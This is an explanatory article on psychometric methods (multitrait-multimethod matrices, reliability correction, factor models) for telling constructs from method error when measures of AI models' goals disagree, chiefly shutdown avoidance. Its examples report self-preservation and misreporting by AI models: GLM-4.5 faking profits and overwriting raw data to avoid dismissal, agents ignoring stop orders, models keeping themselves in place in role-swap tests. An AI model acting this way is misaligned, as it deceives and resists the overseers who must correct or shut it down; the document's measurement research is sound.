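# Telling several constructs from method error when measures of an AI model's goals disagree

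## Why measures of the same goal can disagree

Researchers mainly measure what an AI language model is disposed to pursue by asking it, watching what it chooses in a task, or reading the activations inside its network. The resulting scores often disagree. Psychologists have had the same problem when measuring people since the early twentieth century, and they developed statistical methods for judging whether two conflicting measures are measuring two different things or measuring one thing badly.

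*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM-4.5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in two ways. The first test used 1,000 written scenarios, each with a lawful option that might get the model shut down and a harmful option that would keep it running. In the answers it addressed to users, GLM-4.5 picked the lawful option 90.0% of the time. In the second test, it kept the accounts of a simulated company after being told in its system prompt that consecutive losses would lead to its dismissal. It reported the two profitable years correctly. By the third losing year, it reported a fake profit in four of five runs, and in three of the five it also overwrote the raw data.

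The model's answers indicate that it accepts shutdown, but its bookkeeping indicates that it will commit fraud to avoid it. The bookkeeping is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model disposed to give a board good news would fake the same reports. The profitable years can't distinguish between these explanations, because there was no loss to hide.

The *construct* here, meaning the unobserved property that a researcher wants to measure, is the goal of avoiding shutdown. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, define a closely related construct, self-preservation, as a tendency to resist shutdown or modification even where this conflicts with the assigned objective. A *method* is a way of obtaining a score, and many already exist for shutdown avoidance. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables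 Better Steering* (2026) uses two-option questions and gives a point whenever the model's final letter matches the survival option. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) uses a game in which the number worth the most points also brings a period of shutdown. Lu and colleagues also used a direction in the network's activations that they take to represent self-preservation.

### Four explanations

The first possibility is *random error*, variation that does not repeat when someone takes the same measurement again. Language models pick their words partly by chance, so the same agent may fake a report in one run and file an honest one in the next. GLM-4.5 faked reports in four of five runs, which gives a 95% interval for its true rate of about 28% to above 99%. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If GLM-4.5 really faked reports 10% of the time, roughly its rate of harmful picks in the answers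 to users, a set of five runs would include four or more fakes only about once in 2,000 sets.

*Method variance* is systematic variation in scores that comes from the method and not from the construct. Migliarini and colleagues suspect it in direct questions about survival, because safety training teaches models to deny survival motives regardless of how they would act. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 raised a similar doubt about its own self-reports when, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it repeatedly asked the company to verify them against evidence of its internal states. Agentic tasks introduce other distortions. Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, strongly preferred ethical ways of arguing for its survival in fictional tests and turned to misconduct when the scenario left no other option. The available options are part of the method, so a scenario with only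 one way to survive can produce a high score by itself.

A third explanation is that the scores measure two or more constructs, each of them accurately. What a model endorses when asked may be a different property from what it does midway through a task. Even a single behavioural score can mix several properties. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop orders into recorded sessions of coding agents and sorted the reasons the agents gave for carrying on. In the non-compliant replies on the Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, agents called the order suspicious in 38.6% of cases and put the task first in 22.0%. Wariness of forged instructions and attachment to a task get the same score on this test, and neither amounts to a goal of staying switched on.

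Finally, there may be no settled construct, because nothing in the model is stable enough to be called a goal about shutdown. How strong this claim is depends on what one takes a construct to be. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares several philosophical accounts, though it discusses capabilities such as reasoning rather than goals. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the property exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben finds that hard to defend for language models and prefers the older account of Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, on which a construct gets its meaning from its lawful relations to other constructs and to observations. On their account, one can deny that a model has a shutdown goal if the expected relations fail to appear, without first looking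 for the goal inside the network.

The four explanations predict different things when a researcher repeats a measurement, changes its format or moves it to a new context.

| Explanation | Repeat the same test | Change the format | Move to another context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Scores scatter; the gap closes as runs accumulate | No steady shift | No steady shift |
| Method variance | The gap stays | The gap shrinks or moves with the format | The gap between formats stays much the same |
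| Two or more constructs | The gap stays | The gap stays, if each format still captures its own construct | Each score follows its own construct |
| No settled construct | Answers to one exact prompt may still be stable | Answers shift without a common pattern | Answers shift without a common pattern |

Repeating the measurement is the easiest of these checks, and it rules out random error in at least one case. Lu and colleagues asked models for two answers to every scenario, one to show to users and one to keep hidden, which the prompt described as guiding the model's real actions. OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat took the safe option in 99.1% of its shown answers and the self-preserving one in 92.7% of its hidden answers. Over three repeats, no figure differed from its average by more than 0.2 percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap. But the gap does not show that the hidden answers reveal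 a goal, since asking for a secret thought invites the model to write a character with something to hide. In Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the pattern was reversed, with 98.7% of hidden answers safe and 74.7% of shown ones.

Changing the format also has large effects. In the main runs of Biyani and colleagues, the agent could check a digital signature to see whether a stop order was genuine. A second set of runs used the same tasks and the same six wordings but had no signature to check. Non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 0.0% to 23.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and from 11.7% to 47.5% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. The increase may combine method variance with a second construct, because an unsigned order gives an agent a decent reason to doubt that it is genuine. When the researchers planted stop orders in files that the agents read, where obeying was the mistake, Fable 5 stopped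 once in 32 trials and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 26 times. The replies do little to show whether doubt caused the non-compliance, because 77% of the non-compliant ones in the unsigned runs raised no objection and continued the task. The scoring provides a clearer case of method error. On recorded developer conversations, 18.5% of the replies that counted as non-compliant had agreed to stop, without asking for a delay, but had used the command for postponing.

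The same study shows how hard it is to change only the context. DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted more often than Qwen on one set of coding problems (3.6% against 0.9%) and less often on Terminal-Bench 2 (8.5% against 11.7%). Biyani and colleagues caution that the interfaces and scoring rules differed along with the tasks. The reversal therefore may not mean that the models lack settled dispositions. A settled goal can also be conditional, as with a model that reliably stops for a verified operator and for nobody else.

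Work outside the shutdown problem is mixed on whether models have settled preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to each of seven models' choices in four domains, and the rankings predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944. This shows considerable consistency, but only within one format. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in one-shot elicitation tasks than in strategic games. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found that no single utility function could reproduce the models' numerical judgments, but these judgments were about what a person would pay, so they are weak evidence about the models' own aims.

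### The score equation

Most of the statistical methods for this problem start from one equation:

score = intercept + (loading × construct) + (loading × method) + error

The construct and the method are *factors*, unobserved variables that explain why several scores correlate. A *loading* is how strongly a score depends on a factor. A good measure has a large loading on the construct and a small one on the method. The construct term varies between AI models with the strength of the goal, the method term varies with how each model reacts to this way of testing, and the error term is the part of the score that does not repeat.

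The intercept is the score of a model at zero on both factors, where zero is by convention the average. It captures changes that affect every model equally. If removing the signature check had added 15 points to every model's non-compliance, only the intercept would have changed, and the models would have kept their order. Instead, non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2 rose by 35.8 points for Qwen and 23.0 for Fable 5, and fell by 1.8 for DeepSeek. Explaining these unequal shifts requires a further factor, whether one calls it a method or a second construct.

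If the two factors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the variance of the score is the sum of the squared construct loading, the squared method loading and the error variance. *Reliability* is the share of this variance that repeats across measurements. It includes both squared loadings, so a score can be highly reliable even when very little of its variance comes from the construct.

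A measure can give repeatable results without showing which construct it measures, as in the role-swap test of Migliarini and colleagues. A model decides twice, from the same performance figures, whether a slightly better AI system should replace the one in use. It plays the system in use the first time and the challenger the second. The Self-Preservation Rate is the share of scenarios in which it keeps the old system in the first role and installs the new one in the second. Rates ran from 3.5% to 77.7% over 23 models. The variance between models is about 404 squared percentage points and the average variance between runs about 21, so the reliability is near .95 and the differences between models will recur on another run. Yet a model that argues for whichever side the prompt assigns to it would score 100% without any aversion to shutdown, so the high reliability doesn't show whether the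 models differ in that aversion or in something else, such as a tendency to argue for the assigned side. The rate also depends on settings. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it fell from 69.8% at low reasoning effort to 37.9% at high.

### Correcting for unreliability

Random error also weakens correlations. It adds to the variance of each score and, if the errors in the two measures are independent, adds nothing to what the scores share. The observed correlation therefore understates the link between the repeatable parts. Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, published a correction in 1904:

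corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Suppose that a shutdown questionnaire and an agentic shutdown task correlate at .30 over a large set of models, with reliabilities of .50 and .60. Correcting for unreliability gives .30/√(.50 × .60), or about .55, so random error reduced the correlation by nearly half. If the reliabilities are right, random error cannot be the only reason the measures disagree, because two error-free measures of a single construct would correlate at 1.00. But if both reliabilities were .30, the corrected correlation would be exactly 1.00, and random error would explain all of the disagreement.

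The correction does not remove method variance, because method variance repeats and so is included in the formula's reliabilities as signal. The .55 can therefore arise in at least two ways. In one, both tests measure the same goal, which supplies 30% of the variance in each. Method variance supplies another 20% in the questionnaire and 30% in the task, and error makes up the rest. In the other, there is no method variance, and the tests measure two distinct constructs that correlate at .55. Both cases produce an observed correlation of .30 and reliabilities of .50 and .60, so no calculation from these figures can distinguish them.

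The fourth explanation, which fits the same numbers, is that models have no settled goal about shutdown but differ in how readily they go along with what a prompt seems to invite. If this tendency accounts for 30% of the variance in each score, and the rest of the repeatable variance is specific to each prompt, the correlation is again .30. In this case the correction does some harm, because it enlarges a shared bias along with everything else the two measures share.

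Strong agreement between measures would be ambiguous for the same reason. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models how motivated they were to do various tasks, and in separate sessions had them choose between two tasks and carry one out. The more a model's reported motivation for one task exceeded its reported motivation for the other, the more likely it was to choose that task. This correlation counts against the idea that self-reports are noise, but it could come from a real motivation behind both responses or from a habit of reacting to the same task descriptions in the same way.

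A single correlation can't distinguish the four explanations, because each has enough free parameters to reproduce it. To tell them apart, a researcher has to measure at least one other construct with the same questionnaire and the same kind of task, then check whether scores agree more when they share a construct or when they share a method. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske built this comparison into their 1959 multitrait-multimethod matrix.

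## Campbell and Fiske's matrix of constructs and methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated every test as a combination of content and procedure. A shutdown questionnaire has items about shutdown, but it also has an answer format and a tone that a questionnaire about any other goal could share. Both the content and the procedure produce repeatable differences in scores. Campbell and Fiske therefore asked researchers to measure at least two constructs with at least two methods, using every method on every construct. The correlations among all these scores form the multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) matrix, where "trait" is their word for a construct.

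### The four kinds of cell

One of their examples concerns animal drives, which are somewhat like goals. In 1937 E. E. Anderson measured hunger and thirst in rats with two devices. One was an obstruction box, where a rat must cross a barrier to reach what it wants, and the other was an activity wheel, which records how much a rat runs. The correlations are across rats, with reliabilities in parentheses.

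| | Hunger, box | Thirst, box | Hunger, wheel | Thirst, wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger, box | (.58) | | | |
| Thirst, box | .54 | (not reported) | | |
| Hunger, wheel | .48 | .31 | (.83) | |
| Thirst, wheel | .35 | .33 | .87 | (.92) |

The values in parentheses are correlations between scores for the same construct measured by the same method. The .48 for hunger and the .33 for thirst are for the same construct measured by different methods, and Campbell and Fiske called these cells the validity diagonal. The .54 and the .87 are for different constructs measured by the same method. The remaining values, .31 and .35, are for different constructs measured by different methods.

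Campbell and Fiske proposed four criteria for reading such a table:

1. Correlations between different methods for the same construct should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each of them should exceed the correlations that either score has with scores sharing neither its construct nor its method.
3. Each should also exceed the correlations between different constructs under one method.
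4. The constructs should show the same pattern of correlations with each other within every method and across methods.

Meeting the first criterion is evidence of convergent validity, and the other three concern discriminant validity. In Anderson's data, hunger meets the second criterion (.48 against .31 and .35), and thirst narrowly misses it (.33 against .35). Both fail the third. The fourth needs at least three constructs, and Anderson also measured sex drive. Thirst and sex had the highest correlation in the box and in both sets of comparisons across devices, but in the wheel, hunger and thirst did.

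The .87 correlation is the most damaging figure. How much a rat runs when hungry predicts how much it runs when thirsty about as well as either score predicts its own retest, so the wheel seems to measure mainly a rat's general tendency to run.

Campbell and Fiske found that this was usual, although they had not searched the literature exhaustively. In one study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated at .63 to .78 with each other but at only .10 to .16 with a word-association test of the same four traits. A researcher who saw only the ratings might have concluded that the children differed in general goodness of character.

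### Three explanations of the same correlation

An example shows what the extra cells add. Suppose AI models differ in three goals that are uncorrelated across models: avoiding shutdown, gaining resources and pleasing users. A researcher measures each goal with a questionnaire and an agentic task. For each goal, the two scores correlate at .36.

All scores have a variance of 1, and the factors are uncorrelated unless stated otherwise. The correlation between two scores is then the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor they share.

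In the random-error case, each score loads .6 on its goal and 0 on any method. The goal accounts for .6² = .36 of the variance, so the reliability is .36 and the other .64 is error. The two methods' scores for the same goal correlate at .6 × .6 = .36. Scores for different goals share no factor, so they correlate at 0 even when both come from the questionnaire.

With method variance, each score loads .6 on its goal and .6 on its method, so its reliability rises to .36 + .36 = .72. The questionnaire and the task still share only the goal, so they correlate at .36. But two questionnaire scores for different goals now share the questionnaire factor, so they also correlate at .6 × .6 = .36.

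In the two-construct case, each goal has a stated version, which the questionnaire measures, and an enacted version, which the task measures. The two versions correlate at .50. Each score loads at √.72, or about .85, on its own version, so its reliability is .72. The questionnaire and task scores for the same goal therefore correlate at .85 × .50 × .85, or .36. Different goals are unrelated in both versions, so their scores correlate at 0 within a method.

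| Scores compared | Random error | Method variance | Two constructs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same goal, same method (reliability) | .36 | .72 | .72 |
| Same goal, different methods | .36 | .36 | .36 |
| Different goals, same method | 0 | .36 | 0 |
| Different goals, different methods | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between measures of the same goal by different methods is identical in all three columns, and it is often the only one that researchers report. Method variance shows up in the correlations between different goals measured by the same method. Random error shows up in the reliabilities. When random error is the cause, the reliabilities are .36, equal to the correlation across methods, so two different methods agree as well as two uses of the same method. In the two-construct column, repeating a measure gives a correlation of .72, and changing the method lowers it to .36.

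The four criteria alone would not have told all these cases apart. Random error and two constructs both pass, assuming enough models for a correlation of .36 to be significant, and only method variance fails, on the third criterion. Campbell and Fiske wanted some convergence between methods but did not require complete agreement. They also warned researchers to judge the correlations across methods in light of the reliabilities. In this example, only the reliabilities separate random error from two constructs, so readers can't distinguish the two if the matrix is published without them.

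### Where the matrix leaves the question open

Method error need not affect the scores for every goal. A trained habit of denying survival motives could distort a questionnaire about shutdown without affecting one about resources. Suppose that each of the six scores loads .6 on its goal and .6 on a distortion of its own. The reliability is again .72 and the correlation across methods .36. Questionnaire scores for different goals correlate at 0, because their distortions are unrelated. Every value is the same as in the two-construct column.

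The match is exact because both explanations lead to the same equation. If a stated goal and an enacted goal correlate at .50, a researcher can split each into a shared part and a separate part, each with half the variance. Half of .72 is .36, which gives a loading of .6 on each part. The researcher can call the separate part a distinct construct or a method error without changing any correlation in the matrix. Researchers can therefore detect method variance in the matrix only where it spreads over several goals.

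A second questionnaire with a different format would sometimes help. If the separate part of the first questionnaire's results disappeared under the new format, it probably came from the old wording. If it carried over, it could be a stated goal or a trained denial, and which one the researcher takes it to be depends partly on what they set out to measure. Campbell and Fiske accepted this, noting that a response habit one tester wants to exclude may be the trait another wants to measure.

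Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, describe a similar difficulty in ratings of job performance, in which five raters scored people on four aspects of their work. Scores with neither rater nor aspect in common correlated at .29 on average, compared with .52 for scores from the same rater and .42 for scores on the same aspect. If the .29 is treated as the share of variance due to a general factor, subtracting it from the other two averages leaves 23% for the raters and 13% for the aspects. The remaining 35% mixes random error with effects specific to one rater judging one aspect, which correspond to a distortion specific to one goal. Separating the two requires reliability estimates, which the original study had but most studies don't.

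Correlations above zero between scores that share neither goal nor method can also be ambiguous. Suppose a matrix has reliabilities of .72, correlations of .54 between scores for the same goal from different methods, .36 between scores for different goals from the same method, and .18 where both differ. One explanation is that the goals are uncorrelated but the two methods share some variance, perhaps because both make it obvious that the model is being tested. If the methods correlate at .50, and the goal and the method each account for .36 of each score's variance, all four values are reproduced. Another explanation is that the methods are independent and the goals correlate at one third, which gives the same four values if the goal accounts for .54 of the variance and the method for .18. The goal's estimated contribution is 50% larger in the second explanation, but the two can't be told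 apart from the matrix alone.

To deal with this problem, Campbell and Fiske recommended designing studies with methods that have as little in common as possible and at least two constructs that should be independent in theory. They also pointed out that discrimination is never complete, since a test can be shown to differ only from the other constructs in the matrix. If a shutdown task mostly measured wariness of forged stop orders, a matrix of shutdown avoidance, resource seeking and approval seeking would not reveal it, because wariness is not in the matrix.

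Campbell and Fiske listed three possible explanations for two methods showing no agreement at all: neither method is adequate, one of them measures something else, or the trait is "not a functional unity" and the responses are specific to each test. The third explanation resembles the idea that a model has no settled goal about shutdown. It would fit a result where each method is highly reliable but correlations between the methods are near zero. The same result would also fit two methods that measure unrelated constructs.

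Early critics objected that the criteria set no numerical standard for how well a matrix must meet them. According to Schmitt and Stults, the criteria also rest on unstated assumptions, such as that a method affects measures of all constructs equally. Factor models later made many of these assumptions explicit. In 1959, Campbell and Fiske thought summary statistics were premature because they wanted researchers to use the matrix to find and replace bad tests.

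### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted the criteria to tests of language models, though the tests concern capabilities and safety behaviour more than goals. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They sorted the benchmarks under 11 shared labels, such as reasoning, knowledge, refusal and bias, because benchmark authors often describe loosely what they mean to measure. Desai, Truong and colleagues kept 48 benchmarks after dropping four on which the best model barely outscored the median one and four whose rankings seemed to depend on whether models followed an output format.

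For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues correlated the two rankings of the models. They could not fill in a full matrix because existing benchmarks don't pair every construct with every method. Instead, they compared the average correlation between benchmarks with the same label to the average between benchmarks with different labels.

Safety benchmarks with the same label often failed to converge. The average correlation between benchmarks sharing a label was .29 lower for safety than for capabilities, and many pairs within refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising unsafe content) had correlations that were near zero or negative. A label like "bias" may cover several properties, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made. Random error may also have weakened the correlations, which weren't corrected for unreliability. This error should be small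 for benchmarks scored as a percentage of 1,000 items, where the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, but bias scores that depend on differences between groups can be noisier.

Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. They converged, but when summarization was left out, benchmarks of the same capability correlated no more strongly than benchmarks of different capabilities (a difference of 0.00). Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks therefore fail the second criterion as measures of separate constructs. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove a single dimension of general ability that may drive scores on many benchmarks.

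They checked these results on individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared a statistical model that gives each AI model one ability with one that gives it two, one per benchmark. They scored each statistical model on how well it predicted held-out answers, on a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the second ability raised the score by .012 on average within capability labels and by .032 within safety labels.

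The largest improvement, .062, was between refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless ones. Desai and colleagues count this as successful discrimination, but the two could also be one construct scored in opposite directions. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal (correlation −.42), as one would expect if models differ in how readily they refuse. The one-ability model can't represent an inverse relation, so the researchers reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks. They mention no such step for over-refusal, so some of the .062 may come from the direction of scoring.

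Two bias benchmarks seem to measure something other than bias. BBQ contains questions about ambiguous social situations, such as which of two people who go to the gym is strong, and the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model can get this wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning. Rankings on BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by .15 on average (95% interval .07 to .23). In DecodingTrust-Fair, models predict whether a person earns over $50,000 and are penalised for unequal predictions across race and gender. Its correlation with knowledge benchmarks was negative, and stronger by .14 than its correlation with bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues suggest that models with more knowledge of real inequality make more unequal predictions.

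The label "unsafe behaviour" has a similar weakness. It covers sycophancy, a set of questions about advanced AI risks, and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in fields such as biosecurity. A correlation between WMDP and other knowledge tests is to be expected. The scoring also counts refusals as wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions, so a low score can result from either ignorance or caution.

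The study comes closest to a full matrix when it compares bias benchmarks that score gender and race separately. If these scores measured gender bias and racial bias, the gender scores from two benchmarks should correlate more strongly than the gender and race scores from a single benchmark. Instead, the correlations within a benchmark were higher, by an average of .72. A real link between gender bias and racial bias can't explain this on its own, because it would also raise the correlations between benchmarks. Each benchmark's design therefore has a large effect on the ranking. Each design may still capture its own form of bias, one that extends to both gender and race.

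Desai and colleagues also used the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal to test whether a shared scoring format predicts how strongly two benchmarks correlate better than a shared label does. In a regression that distinguished three formats, the coefficient was .275 for a shared format and .138 for a shared label. When they distinguished only between benchmarks that use a language model as a judge and all the others, the coefficients were .526 and −.058.

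This result is less clear than the gap in the bias scores. According to the study's list of scoring methods, every judge-scored benchmark in this comparison measures refusal, and only one refusal benchmark, a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, is scored without a judge. Judge scoring and refusal are therefore almost the same variable, and the format effect in the regression may largely be the difference between refusing requests and answering questions correctly. The multiple-choice SG-Bench could separate the two, and its rankings did cluster with those of other multiple-choice benchmarks, but it is a single benchmark. Most of the study's main results, including the two about format, held when the researchers analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, but repeating the analysis on other models can't remove an overlap in the benchmarks.

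### A geometric version

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod framework that treats each of a language model's answers as a point in a space, which might have one axis for economic views and another for social ones. It recasts nine existing metrics as distances and spans in this space. Paraphrase instability, for instance, is the average distance between a model's answers to reworded versions of a question and the centre of those answers. Eight of the metrics fall under three supposedly independent traits: instability, position and coverage of different viewpoints. The ninth measures the stability of AI judges. The methods are ways of changing the prompt, such as rewording it, translating it or adding a persona.

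Their matrix lacks the cells needed to detect method variance. It lists each method, a kind of prompt change, under only one trait, with rewording and translation under instability and two-sided questions under coverage. Readers therefore can't tell whether scores agree because they share a method.

Some of the metrics are also mathematically linked. The score for divergence between languages is the average distance between a model's answers in different languages, divided by its paraphrase instability. If the average distance is 1.0, a model with a paraphrase instability of 0.5 gets a divergence score of 2, and one with an instability of 0.1 gets a score of 10. Sakhawat and colleagues would diagnose a language-specific method effect when a model has a high divergence score and low paraphrase instability, but dividing by instability already makes that combination more likely.

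The paper describes itself as systematizing earlier work. Its evidence comes from other groups' studies, and it leaves researchers to fill the matrix with data. It assumes that its three traits are independent, and researchers would need such data to test that assumption.

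## Fitting factor models to the matrix

Campbell and Fiske read their matrices by eye, comparing one correlation with another. Factor models, which became popular for this purpose in the 1970s and 1980s, apply the score equation to every cell at once. In a *confirmatory factor analysis*, a researcher first decides which factors each score depends on. A program then searches for the loadings and factor correlations that best reproduce the observed matrix. If even the best values leave a large mismatch, the data are evidence against the assumed structure.

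### Three ways to represent method variance

The *correlated trait-correlated method model*, or full model, gives each score a loading on one construct factor, a loading on one method factor, and an error term. The construct factors may correlate with each other, and so may the method factors. The researcher assumes that construct factors don't correlate with method factors, which makes it possible to divide each score's variance into construct, method and error parts.

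Three goals measured by three methods produce nine scores, with 9 variances and 36 covariances, or 45 known values. The model has to estimate 9 construct loadings, 9 method loadings, 9 error variances, 3 correlations among goals and 3 among methods, or 33 parameters in all. The difference of 12 is the model's *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent ways the data could contradict it. With only two methods, such as a questionnaire and an agentic task, the six scores provide 21 known values, which is too few to estimate the model's 22 parameters.

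The *correlated uniqueness model* represents method effects without method factors. It lets scores from the same method have correlated uniquenesses, where a score's uniqueness is the variance that its construct factor doesn't explain. If questionnaire scores for shutdown avoidance and resource seeking correlate more than the correlation between the two goals explains, the excess appears as a correlation between the scores' uniquenesses. The model assumes that the effects of different methods are unrelated.

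The psychologist Michael Eid proposed a third model in *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions* (2000). The researcher picks one method as the reference, and each of the other methods gets its own method factor.

| Model | Where method variance appears | Free parameters (three goals, three methods) | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated trait-correlated method | Three correlated method factors | 33 | 12 |
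| Correlated uniqueness | Nine correlations between uniquenesses | 30 | 15 |
| Eid's model | Two correlated method factors, none for the reference method | 28 | 17 |

### Why the full model often fails

A factor model can fail before its fit is judged, either because the program finds no solution or because the solution it finds is impossible, with a negative variance or a correlation above 1. Marsh and Bailey (1991), in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, measured how often this happens. They built 255 matrices from a survey that followed 1,556 American boys over four waves, treating the waves as methods, and another 180 from simulated data. The full model reached a proper solution for 24% of the survey matrices and 22% of the simulated ones, compared with 99% and 96% for the correlated uniqueness model.

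The survey matrices reuse the same boys and the same 21 variables, so the 24% is not a failure rate for published research in general. However, the simulations gave similar results, so the survey data are unlikely to be the cause. The full model did worst when both the matrix and the sample were small. It was then ill-defined for every survey matrix and for 90% of the simulated ones. Marsh and Bailey point out that in a design with three constructs and three methods, the model infers six factors from nine scores.

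The deeper cause is that very different parameter values can produce almost the same matrix. Either correlated methods or correlated goals could explain the earlier matrix, which had correlations of .54 for the same goal across methods, .36 for different goals within a method, and .18 where both differed. Both explanations are full models with equal loadings, and endless others lie between them. For instance, the same matrix results if the goal supplies 45% of each score's variance, the method supplies 27%, goals correlate at .20, and methods correlate at one third.

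A program has no basis for choosing among these solutions, and Eid notes that the full model never has a unique solution when all loadings are equal. Real loadings differ, which may in principle make the solution unique. But when they differ only slightly, many solutions fit almost equally well, and small chance errors in the correlations can make an impossible one fit best.

In *Convergence, Admissibility, and Fit of Alternative Confirmatory Factor Analysis Models*, Lance and Fan (2015) compared six models on 258 previously published samples. One was a version of the full model, rewritten using an idea of David Rindskopf's, that estimates the square root of each error variance instead of the variance itself. Because a square can't be negative, this rules out negative error variances, one kind of impossible solution. In a later simulation, reported in *A Reformulated Correlated Trait–Correlated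 Method Model for Multitrait–Multimethod Data*, Fan and Lance (2016) found that the rewritten model largely avoided the failures.

A proper solution can still be uninformative. Marsh (1989), in an earlier paper also called *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, tried Rindskopf's method on models that had failed in two standard versions. In data on students' views of their own academic ability, the method gave possible values for six of seven such models, but in all six the troublesome estimates were near zero with very large standard errors. The program had stopped at the edge of the permitted range. A researcher who reported only that the solution was proper would hide that the data had not determined it.

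### Choosing a reference method

Eid suggests that the full model may fail because it has one factor too many. In his model, the construct factor is the error-free score on the reference method. The model predicts the other methods' error-free scores from this factor, and a method factor represents what the prediction misses. A regression's residual is uncorrelated with its predictor, so a construct factor and its method factors are uncorrelated by definition.

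Suppose a shutdown questionnaire and an agentic shutdown task correlate at .50 once random error is removed. If the questionnaire is the reference, it predicts .50² = 25% of the task's repeatable variance, and the remaining 75% counts as method-specific. If the task is the reference, 75% of the questionnaire's repeatable variance counts as method-specific instead. The two analyses use the same data and differ only in which measure defines the goal. The method-specific part includes all repeatable variance that the reference doesn't predict, whether it comes from a distortion or from a second construct.

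Eid applied the model to ratings of three abilities in 80 managers, made by the managers themselves, their supervisors and their subordinates. The chi-square statistic, which measures misfit, was 19.51 with self-ratings as the reference, 23.68 with supervisors' ratings and 24.73 with subordinates' ratings, each on 17 degrees of freedom. Eid preferred self-ratings, partly because they contrast naturally with the two kinds of rating by others. Fit alone gives weak grounds for this choice, because none of the three versions misfits significantly at the 5% level.

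Eid's model is also less flexible than the full model. It can't reproduce the matrix with values of .54, .36 and .18, which the full model can reproduce in infinitely many ways. Eid's model allows a task score only one slope on the reference score for its goal. If the questionnaire's reliability is .72, the correlation for the same goal implies a slope of .54/.72 = .75, while the correlations for different goals imply .18/.36 = .50. Only a reliability of 1.08 would make the two slopes equal, and reliability can't exceed 1. A researcher with data like these would have to reject Eid's model even if the full model were true.

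### Testing one construct against two

A researcher can test whether a stated goal and an enacted goal are the same construct by fitting a model that treats them as one and seeing how much worse it fits than a model that separates them. This requires several scores for both the stated goal and the enacted goal. *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods* describes a suitable starting model, which Marsh and Hocevar proposed. It has a separate factor for each pairing of a construct with a method, such as mothers' ratings of hyperactivity and teachers' ratings of hyperactivity.

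Suppose three questionnaires and three agentic tasks all concern shutdown. Scores correlate at .50 within a format and at .25 across formats. A two-factor model, with a stated factor and an enacted factor, reproduces these values exactly if every loading is about .71 and the factors correlate at .50. The restricted model fixes the correlation between the factors at 1, which merges them into one. Its best fit is a correlation of .35 for every pair of scores, which is too low within formats and too high across them.

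The models are *nested*, because the second is the first with one parameter fixed. The second can't fit better than the first, so the researcher tests whether it fits worse by more than chance would produce. If these were the exact correlations in a sample of 50 AI models, fixing the parameter would raise chi-square from 0 to about 19. With one parameter fixed, any rise above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the researcher would reject the single factor.

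But that doesn't establish two constructs. If all six scores load .5 on a single goal and .5 on a factor for their own format, two questionnaires correlate at .25 + .25 = .50, and a questionnaire and a task correlate at .25. These are the same values, so the test has ruled out only a model with one goal and no method variance.

As in Campbell and Fiske's matrix, adding other goals makes the comparison more informative. The researcher compares a model with two factors per goal to a model with one, and includes method factors in both. Merging the two versions of a goal now also requires them to have identical correlations with every other goal. With three goals, the number of correlations among goal factors falls from 15 to 3, so the one-factor-per-goal model adds 12 restrictions that the data can contradict. The method factors still need some restrictions, because a tendency that affects all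 questionnaire answers produces much the same pattern as stated goals that correlate with each other.

Psychologists have run this kind of test on attitudes, where the gap between what people say and how they respond resembles the one in language models. In *A Multitrait-Multimethod Validation of the Implicit Association Test* (2007), Brian Nosek and Frederick Smyth measured 287 people on up to seven attitudes, using self-reports and the Implicit Association Test (IAT). In the IAT, people sort items into paired categories as fast as they can, and the score is based on the difference in their speed under opposite pairings. They modelled method variance separately, then compared a model with one factor per attitude to a model with two correlated factors per attitude, one implicit and one explicit. The two-factor model fitted better, even though the implicit and explicit versions of some attitudes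 were strongly related.

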